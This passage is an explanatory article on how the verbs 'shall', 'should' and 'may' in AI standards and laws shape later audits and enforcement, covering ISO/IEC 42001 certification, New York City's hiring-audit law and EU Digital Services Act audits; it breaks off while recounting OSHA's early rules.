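# How "shall", "should" and "may" in AI standards and codes affect later accountability

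## What do "shall", "should" and "may" mean in a standard?

A standard is a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Standards cover subjects such as the dimensions of electrical connectors and the format of messages between computers. In recent years standards bodies have also written standards for artificial intelligence, many of which cover how a company manages the risks of an AI system and what evidence it keeps. A code of practice serves a similar purpose but is less formal. It sets out commitments or guidance for a sector, and may be purely voluntary or have some recognition in law.

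Some clauses in a standard set out what a company has to do, and others only give advice. The verb usually shows which, with "shall" marking a requirement and "should" marking advice. The choice between them matters years later, when an AI system has injured someone or an inspector is investigating, and the company and its critics disagree about whether a clause was an obligation or a suggestion. While a committee is drafting, though, it can look like a matter of style.

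### The verb rules of ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint rulebook for drafting their standards, the ISO/IEC Directives. Part 2 covers structure and wording, and its ninth edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) assigns a verb to each kind of clause. That edition still appears to be current, since the new text of Part 1, reproduced in slides by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026), cites it.

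Standards use "shall" to state a requirement. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a requirement sets out "objectively verifiable criteria", and anyone who wants to claim conformance with the document may not deviate from them. Because the criteria must be verifiable, drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", which is a matter of opinion, and they must leave out any requirement that nobody can check. The ban on deviation applies only when conformance is claimed, so it does not cover a company that makes no such claim.

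Drafters use "should" for a recommendation, meaning a choice or course of action they think particularly suitable, "without necessarily mentioning or excluding others". They use "should not" for a course they disfavour but do not prohibit. This definition does not require a reader who does otherwise to have a reason or to give one.

In a standard, "may" expresses permission, meaning consent or liberty to do something, and "can" expresses possibility or capability. Everyday English blurs the two, but ISO/IEC tell drafters not to write "can" where they mean "may". In an AI standard, "the provider may test the system on synthetic data" would permit this testing, while "the system can produce false outputs" would only describe how such systems behave.

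ISO/IEC forbid "must" as a substitute for "shall", so that readers don't confuse the document's own requirements with obligations from elsewhere. They reserve "must" for "external constraints", meaning laws of nature or conditions in particular countries that affect the user but don't originate in the document. (A separate rule keeps legal and contractual requirements out of standards altogether.) Suppose an AI standard mentions that providers in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that doesn't report one may well have broken the law, but the word "must" does not make reporting a requirement of the standard.

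Phrases such as "has to" and "only … is permitted" also count as requirements, though drafters may use them only where "shall" will not fit the grammar. In test procedures, a plain imperative ("Switch on the recorder") also states a requirement. Counting the "shalls" in a standard therefore gives a decent but inexact estimate of its requirements. The previous edition listed "may not" as a negative permission, equivalent to "it is not required that", while most readers, and nearly all lawyers, would take it for a prohibition. The 2021 edition abolished negative permissions and also warned against using "may not" to mean "shall not", which leaves the phrase with no proper use in a new standard. ISO/IEC also tell French drafters not to use "devrait", the obvious equivalent of "should", for a recommendation.

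### The internet's version

Engineers who write internet protocols use a different scheme for these words, which offers another possible meaning of "should". Other standards organisations have borrowed it. Evidence from its use in protocols applies to AI only by analogy, because a protocol describes how machines exchange messages, while an AI standard mostly describes how an organisation behaves.

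Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined the words for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose specifications go by the name of RFCs. MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL all mark an absolute requirement, so the verb that ISO/IEC keep for outside constraints is here simply the strongest word available. SHOULD means that valid reasons may exist, in particular circumstances, to ignore an item, but "the full implications must be understood and carefully weighed" first. An engineer who ignores an ISO/IEC "should" out of habit has done nothing that the ISO/IEC definition rules out. An engineer who ignores an IETF SHOULD out of habit has skipped a step. Bradner did not ask anyone to write the reasons down, though, and named nobody to check them, so the weighing can easily go unrecorded. (American rules for auditing company accounts give "should" more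 force still.)

Bradner uses MAY to mark an item as truly optional, but permitting one vendor to choose creates a requirement for others. A product that leaves the item out MUST still work with one that includes it, perhaps with reduced functionality, and vice versa.

Bradner's text noted that authors often capitalise these words, which left people arguing over what a lower-case "should" meant. Twenty years later Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, clarified that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. Leiba added that a sentence can set out what an implementation has to do without using any of the key words. The IETF's steering group, the IESG (2025), later gave the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", where CR and LF are the two characters that end a line. The sentence looks like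 a description, but a client that sends something else is doing it wrong. ISO/IEC forbids drafters to express a requirement, recommendation or permission in any verbal form outside its official lists. The absence of "shall" and its listed equivalents is therefore good evidence that there is no requirement in an ISO standard, but weak evidence in an RFC.

The IESG wrote its statement because use of the words had become "less crisp". It complained about authors who choose SHOULD only to avoid committing to a MUST. It also complained about SHOULDs with no account of what happens to those who ignore them, which it called less valuable than SHOULDs that come with reasons. Eleven months later, a reviewer of a draft specification for the web cited the statement as authority that a SHOULD "cannot appear alone", a stronger claim than the IESG had made. Thomson (2026), replying for the draft, conceded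 that its SHOULDs were unfortunate but attributed them to the protocol environment, saying that the web's main protocol is full of them for the same reasons. The case is small and harmless, but a later reader had treated advice about drafting as something like a rule.

### Normative and informative text

Besides using these verbs, drafters signal the status of text by dividing a standard into normative and informative parts. In the ISO/IEC scheme, normative text describes the document's scope or sets out its provisions, which include requirements, recommendations and permissions. Informative text helps people understand or use the document, or gives background.

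Normative text in a standard includes recommendations as well as requirements, though people often take "normative" to mean "mandatory". For example, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work), has a normative annex of implementation guidance that mostly uses "should".

A European draft from May 2026 shows how much the division matters. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, wrote *AI Risk Management* (2026) at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The draft requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify acceptable levels. This "shall" clause therefore lets a provider choose the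 test by which others will judge it.

The draft has three annexes that give examples of hazards, guidance on interferences with fundamental rights, and an explanation of what counts as objective evidence in setting the criteria. A reader could use them to judge whether a provider has chosen its criteria well, but all three are informative, so they set no requirements. A provider whose criteria are less thorough than the annexes suggest has missed a requirement only if it also falls short of something in the numbered clauses.

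An old rule in ISO/IEC's own rulebook addresses a related problem. It lets a standard leave some product characteristics to the supplier, who then has to state them, but this approach is unacceptable for health and safety requirements. The rule concerns performance data for products, so it does not settle whether a committee may leave risk criteria to an AI provider.

A standard's list of normative references names other documents whose content, in whole or in part, also becomes a requirement of the standard. *AI Risk Management* lists one, a companion draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. If a reference has no date, the latest edition applies, so a company's obligations under a standard can change when a committee revises a document that the standard references.

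Finally, the type of document limits what it can contain. An ISO or IEC Technical Specification may include requirements, but a Technical Report is not allowed to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Even a strongly worded sentence in a Technical Report therefore doesn't count as any of these.

### The force of a clause and the status of a document

The verb sets how strong a clause is for people who have accepted the document, but it doesn't determine whether anyone has to accept it. ISO/IEC state that a document "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it", though legislation or a contract can impose one by referring to it. Bradner similarly noted that the requirement level of an RFC modifies the force of the words inside it.

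A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds a company only if the company claims to conform to the standard, signs a contract that requires conformity, or is subject to a law that makes the standard compulsory.

Unlike a standard, legislation binds the providers it applies to whether or not they claim conformity. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, gives Article 8(1) of the Act as an example of an obligation, under which high-risk AI systems "shall" comply with the requirements that the Act sets for them. The Act also contains many "shoulds", but EU legislators keep that verb for the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties by themselves.

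| | A "shall" clause | A "should" clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary document** | *AI Risk Management*: providers have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. This binds a provider that claims conformity, has promised it in a contract, or falls under a law that demands it. | ISO/IEC 42001, implementation guidance: an organisation's business strategy should inform its AI policy. An organisation can do otherwise and still claim conformity. |
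| **Binding document** | AI Act, Article 8(1): high-risk AI systems have to comply with the Act's requirements. This applies whether or not anyone has claimed anything. | AI Act, recital 27: where possible, the design and use of AI models should reflect a set of ethical principles. This guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own. |

A document can move from one row to the other, or part of the way, without any change in its wording. The European standard on quality management for AI providers is making such a move. The October 2025 draft of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out how a provider should organise itself to meet the AI Act. The formal vote closed in June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulation, records adoption on 12 July and entry into force on 14 October. Entry into force does not oblige any company to follow the standard. *The first draft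 AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, tied the legal effect to a further step, citation in the EU's Official Journal. After that, meeting the "shall" clauses can give a provider a presumption of conformity with the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics as the European standard and also has "shall" clauses. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the final text of the Act, and that the standard stayed outside the European process. The committee behind the European standard added an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A provider could therefore find two closely related clauses side by side, both with "shall", but only the European one is a candidate for that effect under the Act.

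### The same verbs in legislation

Laws and standards share a vocabulary, which can lead readers to interpret them in the same way. To translate the AI Act into formal logic, Lawniczak had to define what its verbs mean. "Shall" normally expresses an obligation and "shall not" a prohibition, while "may" and "is empowered to" express permission. These basic meanings would be familiar to someone who drafts ISO standards.

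But "shall" in legal texts can also be constitutive, meaning that it makes something the case without telling anyone to act. *AI Risk Management* contains an example. The committee adopted the Act's definition of a post-market monitoring system but dropped "all" from "all activities", then restored it in a note: "activities shall mean all activities". No provider could breach that sentence, because it only defines a word.

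The consequences of a breach differ too. A company that misses a "shall" in a voluntary standard may lose its claim to conform, and it is free to stop following the standard. Lawniczak points to clauses in the Act that apply only after someone has breached another clause. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Some of these follow-up duties fall on someone other than the party in breach, such as the authority that must investigate when an approved testing body no longer meets the rules. She also distinguishes duties on a particular kind of person from general ones. The subject of Article 8(1) is AI systems, which cannot be held accountable, so Article 16 is needed to place duties on the provider.

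"May" causes the most visible conflict between the AI Act's wording and the rules for standards. The Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it might keep changing once in use. The draft of *AI Risk Management* uses the same definition but says "can exhibit adaptiveness", and a source note records the change. The committee also changed "may result" to "can result" in the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers use resulting from foreseeable human behaviour. The notes give no reason, but the verb rules explain the changes well enough. A reader trained on standards takes "may" as giving permission, and would read the Act's wording as permitting misuse to result from human behaviour, which makes no sense.

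Replacing "may" with "can" introduces a slight ambiguity. ISO/IEC use "can" for capability as well as possibility, so a reader who insisted on the first sense could take "can exhibit adaptiveness" to mean that a system must be capable of adapting to count as an AI system. The Act's "may" leaves adaptiveness optional. Nothing suggests that the committee wanted to narrow the definition, and it recorded the change as a minor wording change, alongside the removal of "means a". If the two texts conflicted in a dispute, the Act would prevail, since a standard cannot amend a law.

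Disputes of that kind reach people who did not draft the standard. An auditor checks whether a company meets the requirements of the standard it claims to follow, and reports a nonconformity where it does not. A regulator checks whether the company has broken the law, and may use a standard to help work out what the law requires. A court, often after someone has been harmed, decides whether the company is liable for what happened, and may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even where the standard uses only "should".

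## How do auditors treat each kind of clause?

Companies often hire an outside auditor to check whether they conform to a standard. The auditor works for a certification body, a firm that issues a certificate if the company passes. An accreditation body checks the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) governs audits of all management systems, from quality to information security, and a newer supplement adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces most of the text of both documents.

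### From criteria to certificate

The certification body first sets the audit criteria, which its auditors will compare with what they find. The criteria have to include the standard's requirements and the processes and documents that the client has developed for its own management system. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which concentrate on companies' audits of themselves and their suppliers, also list an organisation's own policies as possible criteria. A company can therefore create requirements for itself. If its procedure says that engineers will review every model each quarter, an auditor can hold it to that, even where the standard only recommends a review.

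The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly from documents, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether practice matches the documents. They can't look at everything, so they take samples, and must warn the client that sampling introduces uncertainty. An auditor who picks five of a company's forty AI models and finds that staff tested all five has some evidence, but not proof, that they tested the other thirty-five.

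If the evidence shows that the company has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, quotes the two grades of nonconformity from ISO/IEC 17021-1 in *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity*. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can count as a major one if together they show that the system is failing.

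The auditor has to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence in detail, but must not suggest the cause or a solution. The company analyses the cause and proposes a correction and a corrective action. If the auditor found a model in use with no bias test, the correction would be to test that model. The corrective action would address the cause, perhaps by changing the release process so that nobody can deploy an untested model.

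The grade determines how much the company has to prove before it gets a certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the company has fixed the problem. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan for fixing the problem. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification. Auditors then return at least once a calendar year and carry out a full recertification in the third year. The certification body must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

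In a case that European Accreditation dates to March 2018, the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected to the lighter treatment of minor nonconformities. A company seeking certification to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, had left two required topics out of its management review, senior managers' periodic check of the system. The certification body called this minor because the quality department had dealt with both topics anyway. The company added them to its template and promised to use it the following year, and the certification body issued the certificate. RvA complained that the certification body had done so even though its own audit showed that the company did not meet every requirement. RvA wanted proof of an effective fix whenever a company failed a requirement, however the failure was graded. The reply was that conditional closure, with a check at the next audit, is the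 intent of the 2015 rules.

RvA's case comes from quality management, but the same definitions apply to audits of AI management systems. Auditors must record any breach of a "shall" clause they find evidence of, yet a company can hold a valid certificate while known breaches remain open. The reply also pointed out that intended results differ even between similar organisations in the same business, which leaves room to argue about how serious a breach is. A company that defines its AI management system's main purpose as reliable service could try to present a missed fairness test as minor. This would be harder for a company that has promised job applicants fair treatment.

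### What an auditor can do about an ignored "should"

An auditor can't record a nonconformity against a "should" clause, even if the company ignored it carelessly and without a reason, because a nonconformity has to name a requirement and "should" clauses aren't requirements. If the auditor does so anyway, the company can contest the finding and, if necessary, appeal to people at the certification body who took no part in the audit.

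Unless the certification scheme prohibits it, the auditor can instead record an opportunity for improvement, which is a note that something could be better. The auditor still may not recommend a specific solution, and the company does not have to analyse the cause, submit a plan or take any other action. A separate rule forbids auditors to record an actual nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement. Without that rule, an auditor who wanted to keep a client happy could report an unmet "shall" as if it were a "should".

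An ignored recommendation can also lead the auditor to a requirement that the company has not met. If the company has written the recommendation into its own procedures as something staff will do, it is part of the audit criteria. The omission may also show that the company did not properly carry out a step the standard requires, such as a risk assessment. In either case, the auditor cites the procedure or the requirement, not the "should" clause.

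Auditors have to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but a note to the same clause says that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Nobody breaches a "may" clause by declining to use it, but many permissions come with conditions for those who do. For example, a certification body may combine an AI audit with audits of other management systems, provided that it can demonstrate that the combined audit meets every requirement for the AI certificate. If it combines the audits and can't demonstrate this, it has acted outside the permission, and an accreditation assessor could record a nonconformity.

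### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements in two places, and they are not equally binding. Clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. They require an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their impacts on people and society, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in these clauses.

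Annex A lists 38 controls, or specific measures for managing AI risks, in nine groups on subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. Annex B gives normative guidance on implementing them, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* describes Annex A as normative too.

The controls in Annex A use "shall", but an organisation can leave out those it does not need if it explains why. This comply-or-explain rule comes from clause 6.1.3, which requires the organisation to decide which controls its risks call for, check its list against Annex A for any necessary controls it has missed, and write a statement of applicability. The statement lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. For example, a company that only buys finished AI systems might reasonably leave out controls on development.

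If a company leaves out a control without giving a justification, the auditor records a nonconformity against clause 6.1.3, not against the control. If the statement lists a control as implemented and nobody has implemented it, the auditor can record that failure directly. Weak justifications are harder to handle. An auditor can't reject one merely because another company would have chosen differently, but can compare it with the company's own risk assessment. If the assessment identifies biased training data as a serious risk but the statement excludes the controls on data quality as irrelevant, the auditor can record the inconsistency.

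Annex B is weaker still. Organisations do not have to justify departures from its guidance in the statement of applicability, but clause 6.1.3 requires them to consider that guidance when they implement controls. A company could therefore have a nonconformity if its staff never read Annex B, even though it is free to reject every suggestion there after considering it. SHOULD in internet standards works in much the same way. A line in the minutes of a meeting can be enough evidence that a company considered Annex B.

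### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of AI auditors

Checking whether a company has justified its choices takes more technical judgment than checking whether a document exists. The supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, 2025), sets out who may do this work and how.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Together, the team has to understand subjects such as risk assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. A team leader normally needs experience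 under someone who has led at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but audits of information security systems can count in place of the AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication.

The training rule uses both "shall" and "should". Every auditor "shall" complete the 24 hours of training, after which the trainee "should be capable" of applying the material to a specific case. An accreditation assessor can record a shortfall in hours as a nonconformity, but could not use the "should" sentence alone against an auditor who completed the course and learned little. Other clauses fill much of this gap by requiring certification bodies to verify that auditors have the skills to apply their knowledge.

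The certification body must not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also must not carry out their internal audits, even if these are called "inspections" or "assessments". It needs insurance, or an alternative, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

Before the audit, the certification body has to ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do the audit without that information, it can't take place until the client grants suitable access. A company can refuse, but it won't get the certificate.

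Auditors have to determine whether the AI management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, and whether the client has achieved its objectives for the system. These judgments require much more than checking paperwork, although all three start from choices the client made.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company that advertised a hiring model as "ISO 42001 certified" would therefore be misusing the certificate. Outsiders can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the body does not have to give them the statement of applicability, so they may be unable to learn which controls the company left out. The certificate does not give a presumption of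 conformity with the EU AI Act, or establish whether certified companies behave any better.

### One bias-testing clause in three wordings

Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applicants. In the past year, 200 men and 200 women applied through it, and it put forward 80 of the men and 48 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, so the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.60. As a rule of thumb, American employment lawyers often think a difference deserves a closer look when the ratio is below 0.80.

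A committee could write a clause on this in at least three ways:

- **Requirement:** The organisation shall test each hiring model for sex bias every twelve months, shall record the result, and shall not use a model with an impact ratio below 0.80.
- **Recommendation:** The same sentence, with "should" and "should not" throughout.
- **Requirement with self-set criteria:** The organisation shall define criteria for acceptable sex bias in its hiring models, shall test each model against them every twelve months and record the result, and shall not use a model that fails.

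| What the auditor finds | Requirement | Recommendation | Requirement with self-set criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the model. | Nonconformity | Opportunity for improvement at most | Nonconformity |
| Staff say that they tested it, but there is no record. | Nonconformity | Opportunity for improvement at most | Nonconformity |
| The test gave 0.60, the company set no limit of its own, and the model is in use. | Nonconformity | Opportunity for improvement at most | Nonconformity, for the missing criteria |
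| The test gave 0.60, the company's own limit is 0.50, and the model is in use. | Nonconformity, since the clause fixes the limit at 0.80 | Opportunity for improvement at most | No nonconformity against this clause |

Under the first wording, most of the argument would be about whether the nonconformity is minor or major. If the company tested one of its ten models a month late, the auditor would probably call this minor. If it has no testing process, there is significant doubt that it controls its models effectively, which would point to a major nonconformity.

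The second wording gives the auditor little to check unless the company has made promises elsewhere. If the company's own procedure says "we test every model annually and withdraw any that scores below 0.80", the auditor can cite that procedure. This gives cautious companies a reason to keep their procedures vague and commit to nothing beyond the standard.

In the last row of the table, the company has done everything the third wording requires. It set a limit, tested the model and recorded the result, and the model passed. But the company selects women at little more than half the rate of men. An auditor who thinks a limit of 0.50 is far too low can't record a nonconformity for that reason alone. The auditor's best remaining option is to look for a conflict with another requirement. For example, a limit of 0.50 would be hard to reconcile with the company's risk assessment if the company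 had concluded there that even moderate bias would cause serious harm. But the company also wrote the risk assessment, and could have written it to fit the limit.

A requirement that lets a company set its own criteria is still more useful than a recommendation, because the company must choose a number and record how each model did against it, and a regulator or court could ask about that number later. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control of this type, which requires an organisation to define measures for verifying and validating its AI systems and to specify criteria for using those measures. A single wording for every hiring model would be difficult to agree on, which may be why the committee left the choice open.

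### New York City's hiring audits

Laws can also require audits. The best-studied example for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. It prohibits employers from relying on an "automated employment decision tool" that nobody has audited for bias in the previous year, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. Employers also have to publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.60 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching this law, though it might still face a discrimination claim under another.

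The main requirement is thus about as strong as legal language gets. The problem is the definition of the tools it covers. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the definition's very broad opening words, "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics". But the tool must also issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the definition further in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

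An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV and an interview can say that the score never outweighs the other two. Outsiders cannot easily disprove this, because it depends on how recruiters weigh the three in their heads.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for what a job applicant would be able to find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires, which is under 5% of the employers in each case. These figures aren't compliance rates, because an employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a later study of hiring software,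 cites employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools as a reason for its limited efficacy.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools might have been fair, or employers with worse results might have decided that the law did not cover them. The researchers suggested employers' discretion as a possible explanation, but readers can't tell from the published audits which explanation is right.

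Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that New York's law had not established an effective auditing regime. They blamed, among other things, a definition that had narrowed under industry lobbying and auditors' difficulty in getting data. Their interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some of this is a problem of wording, since the law does not define an independent auditor clearly enough to settle the argument. But clearer wording would not solve the data problem, because an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing who applied and who got through. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access and uncertainty about fairness metrics among the obstacles algorithm auditors frequently meet, so New York's data problem is not unusual.

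Even when an employer accepts that the law applies, the auditor must still make many choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows one way to fill the gap, by deriving audit criteria from the text of the law and from experience of such audits. An ISO auditor usually receives criteria that a committee has already agreed, whereas the New York auditor helps to write them, so two competent auditors could write different ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also reported difficulties with data reliability, the choice of metrics and the groups of people that the law's tests leave out. They work for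 Eticas.ai, which built software for these audits, so they have both practical knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

One of the open choices can hide bias entirely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between separate impact ratios for each position and a single ratio for all positions combined. The official example appears to combine the data, even across employers that use the same vendor. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for warehouse jobs, and 20% of men and 40% of women for office jobs, with equal numbers applying for each. The ratio for either job is 0.50. When the data are combined, both sexes have a selection rate of 30%, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. An auditor who followed the example would have done nothing wrong, but the published result would not show applicants the disparity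 in either job.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's department had found one.

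Both teams applied the same law, so a badly drafted definition can't by itself explain why one found so much more than the other. Most of that gap looks like a failure of enforcement. But the 17 are only potential breaches, and the Comptroller's team had to work within the same definition. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An inspector applying the definition has the least evidence in those cases. A more active inspector could demand internal records and ask recruiters how they use the scores, but would still have to prove how much weight the scores carried.

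Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The problems they list include inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete documentation and limited proactive enforcement, all of which the city can fix without changing the definition.

### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

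Scope causes less trouble under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, because the European Commission designates by name the platforms and search engines that must be audited. These are the ones with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law covers recommendation algorithms and targeted advertising, but many of its duties have little to do with AI, so applying its lessons to AI standards relies partly on analogy.

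Article 37 requires these companies to commission an independent audit at least once a year. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The second cycle covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

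Many of the DSA's duties contain words that it does not define. Article 16, for example, requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". An auditor can't test "timely" without a number of hours or days, and the Commission's audit regulation leaves the platform to set one. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the audit criteria are based on the internal benchmarks that the platform's management uses to evaluate its own compliance. Many audit firms and platforms recommended that the Commission remove from its draft any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, and the Commission did so. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too easy can say so in a "positive with comments" opinion.

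Much of the DSA therefore resembles the third wording of the bias-testing clause, although the law does not present it that way. The Act uses "shall", but the platform defines adjectives such as "timely", and the auditor checks the platform against that definition. The 2025 audit report for X (2025), the social network, makes X responsible for determining which obligations and commitments apply, interpreting them and developing benchmarks "as needed". DSA auditors have an official place to comment on a lax benchmark, but they can still give a positive opinion after doing so. The benchmark is binding only within the audit, since the Commission and the courts can interpret "timely" for themselves.

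As a result, it is hard to compare one platform with another. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, likened the first round to financial auditing with no standard processes or definitions, and argued that an audit's value depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined the key terms. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, found that between the first and second years positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages alone don't show whether platforms improved after a year of recommendations, learned to write benchmarks they could meet, or both.

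Auditors sometimes give no opinion. Article 37 allows this when they cannot audit something or reach a conclusion, but they must explain why. Vague wording can be a reason, if neither the law nor the platform supplies a usable test. Commission investigations are another obstacle, and KPMG noted that they constrained the overall conclusions in the second year. An auditor may be reluctant to declare a platform compliant while the regulator is preparing a case that it isn't. But FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, still gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was actively investigating, as DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts.

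Article 37 also covers commitments that a platform has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. Joining a code is voluntary, but once a platform has signed up to a commitment, the auditor must give an opinion on it just as on a legal duty. These audits have a short record because the first codes, on hate speech and disinformation, gained their status under the DSA only in 2025, after the first round of reports. The disinformation code took effect in July of that year, when the audit period for several large platforms had already ended or was about to. In X's report, the company is responsible for deciding which commitments apply to it, as well as which obligations, so the problem of scope seen in New York could arise here too.

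The DSA Observatory reports that after FTI's critical audit, X hired a different firm, BDO, for the next one, and reads this as an alternative to acting on FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, since companies often change auditors. But platforms choose and pay their auditors, and firms bidding for the work will know that X replaced FTI after a critical audit. The recitals of the Commission's audit regulation, published on EUR-Lex, state that platforms "should in no circumstance interfere" with an audit or its conclusions, and Article 37 of the DSA forbids them to influence it unduly. Neither provision requires a platform to keep an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes, so changing the verbs would not remove this pressure on auditors.

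## Can a regulator enforce a clause that says only "should"?

A certification auditor can do little about a company that ignores a recommendation, and a regulator may also struggle, even with inspectors, fines and access to the courts. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces workplace safety rules, spent much of the 1970s trying to enforce recommendations it had taken from industry standards. It mostly lost, and in 1984 it deleted most of them. The cases involve scaffolds and cranes, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and some depended on the wording of one American statute.

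### How OSHA came to have rules that said "should"

When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it wanted safety rules in force quickly. The Act normally requires the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a rule. For two years, Section 6(a) let the Secretary skip those steps when adopting a "national consensus standard". A recognised standards body had to have written the standard after hearing diverse views, and the people it affected had to have reached "substantial agreement" on it, so in effect they had already had their chance to object.

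The Act took effect in April 1971. A month later the Secretary issued a large set of rules, many of them copied from standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the National Fire Protection Association. The ANSI codes in the cases below used "shall" for mandatory rules and "should" for advisory ones, much as ISO and IEC do now. The Secretary announced that the new rules contained only the mandatory provisions of the source standards.

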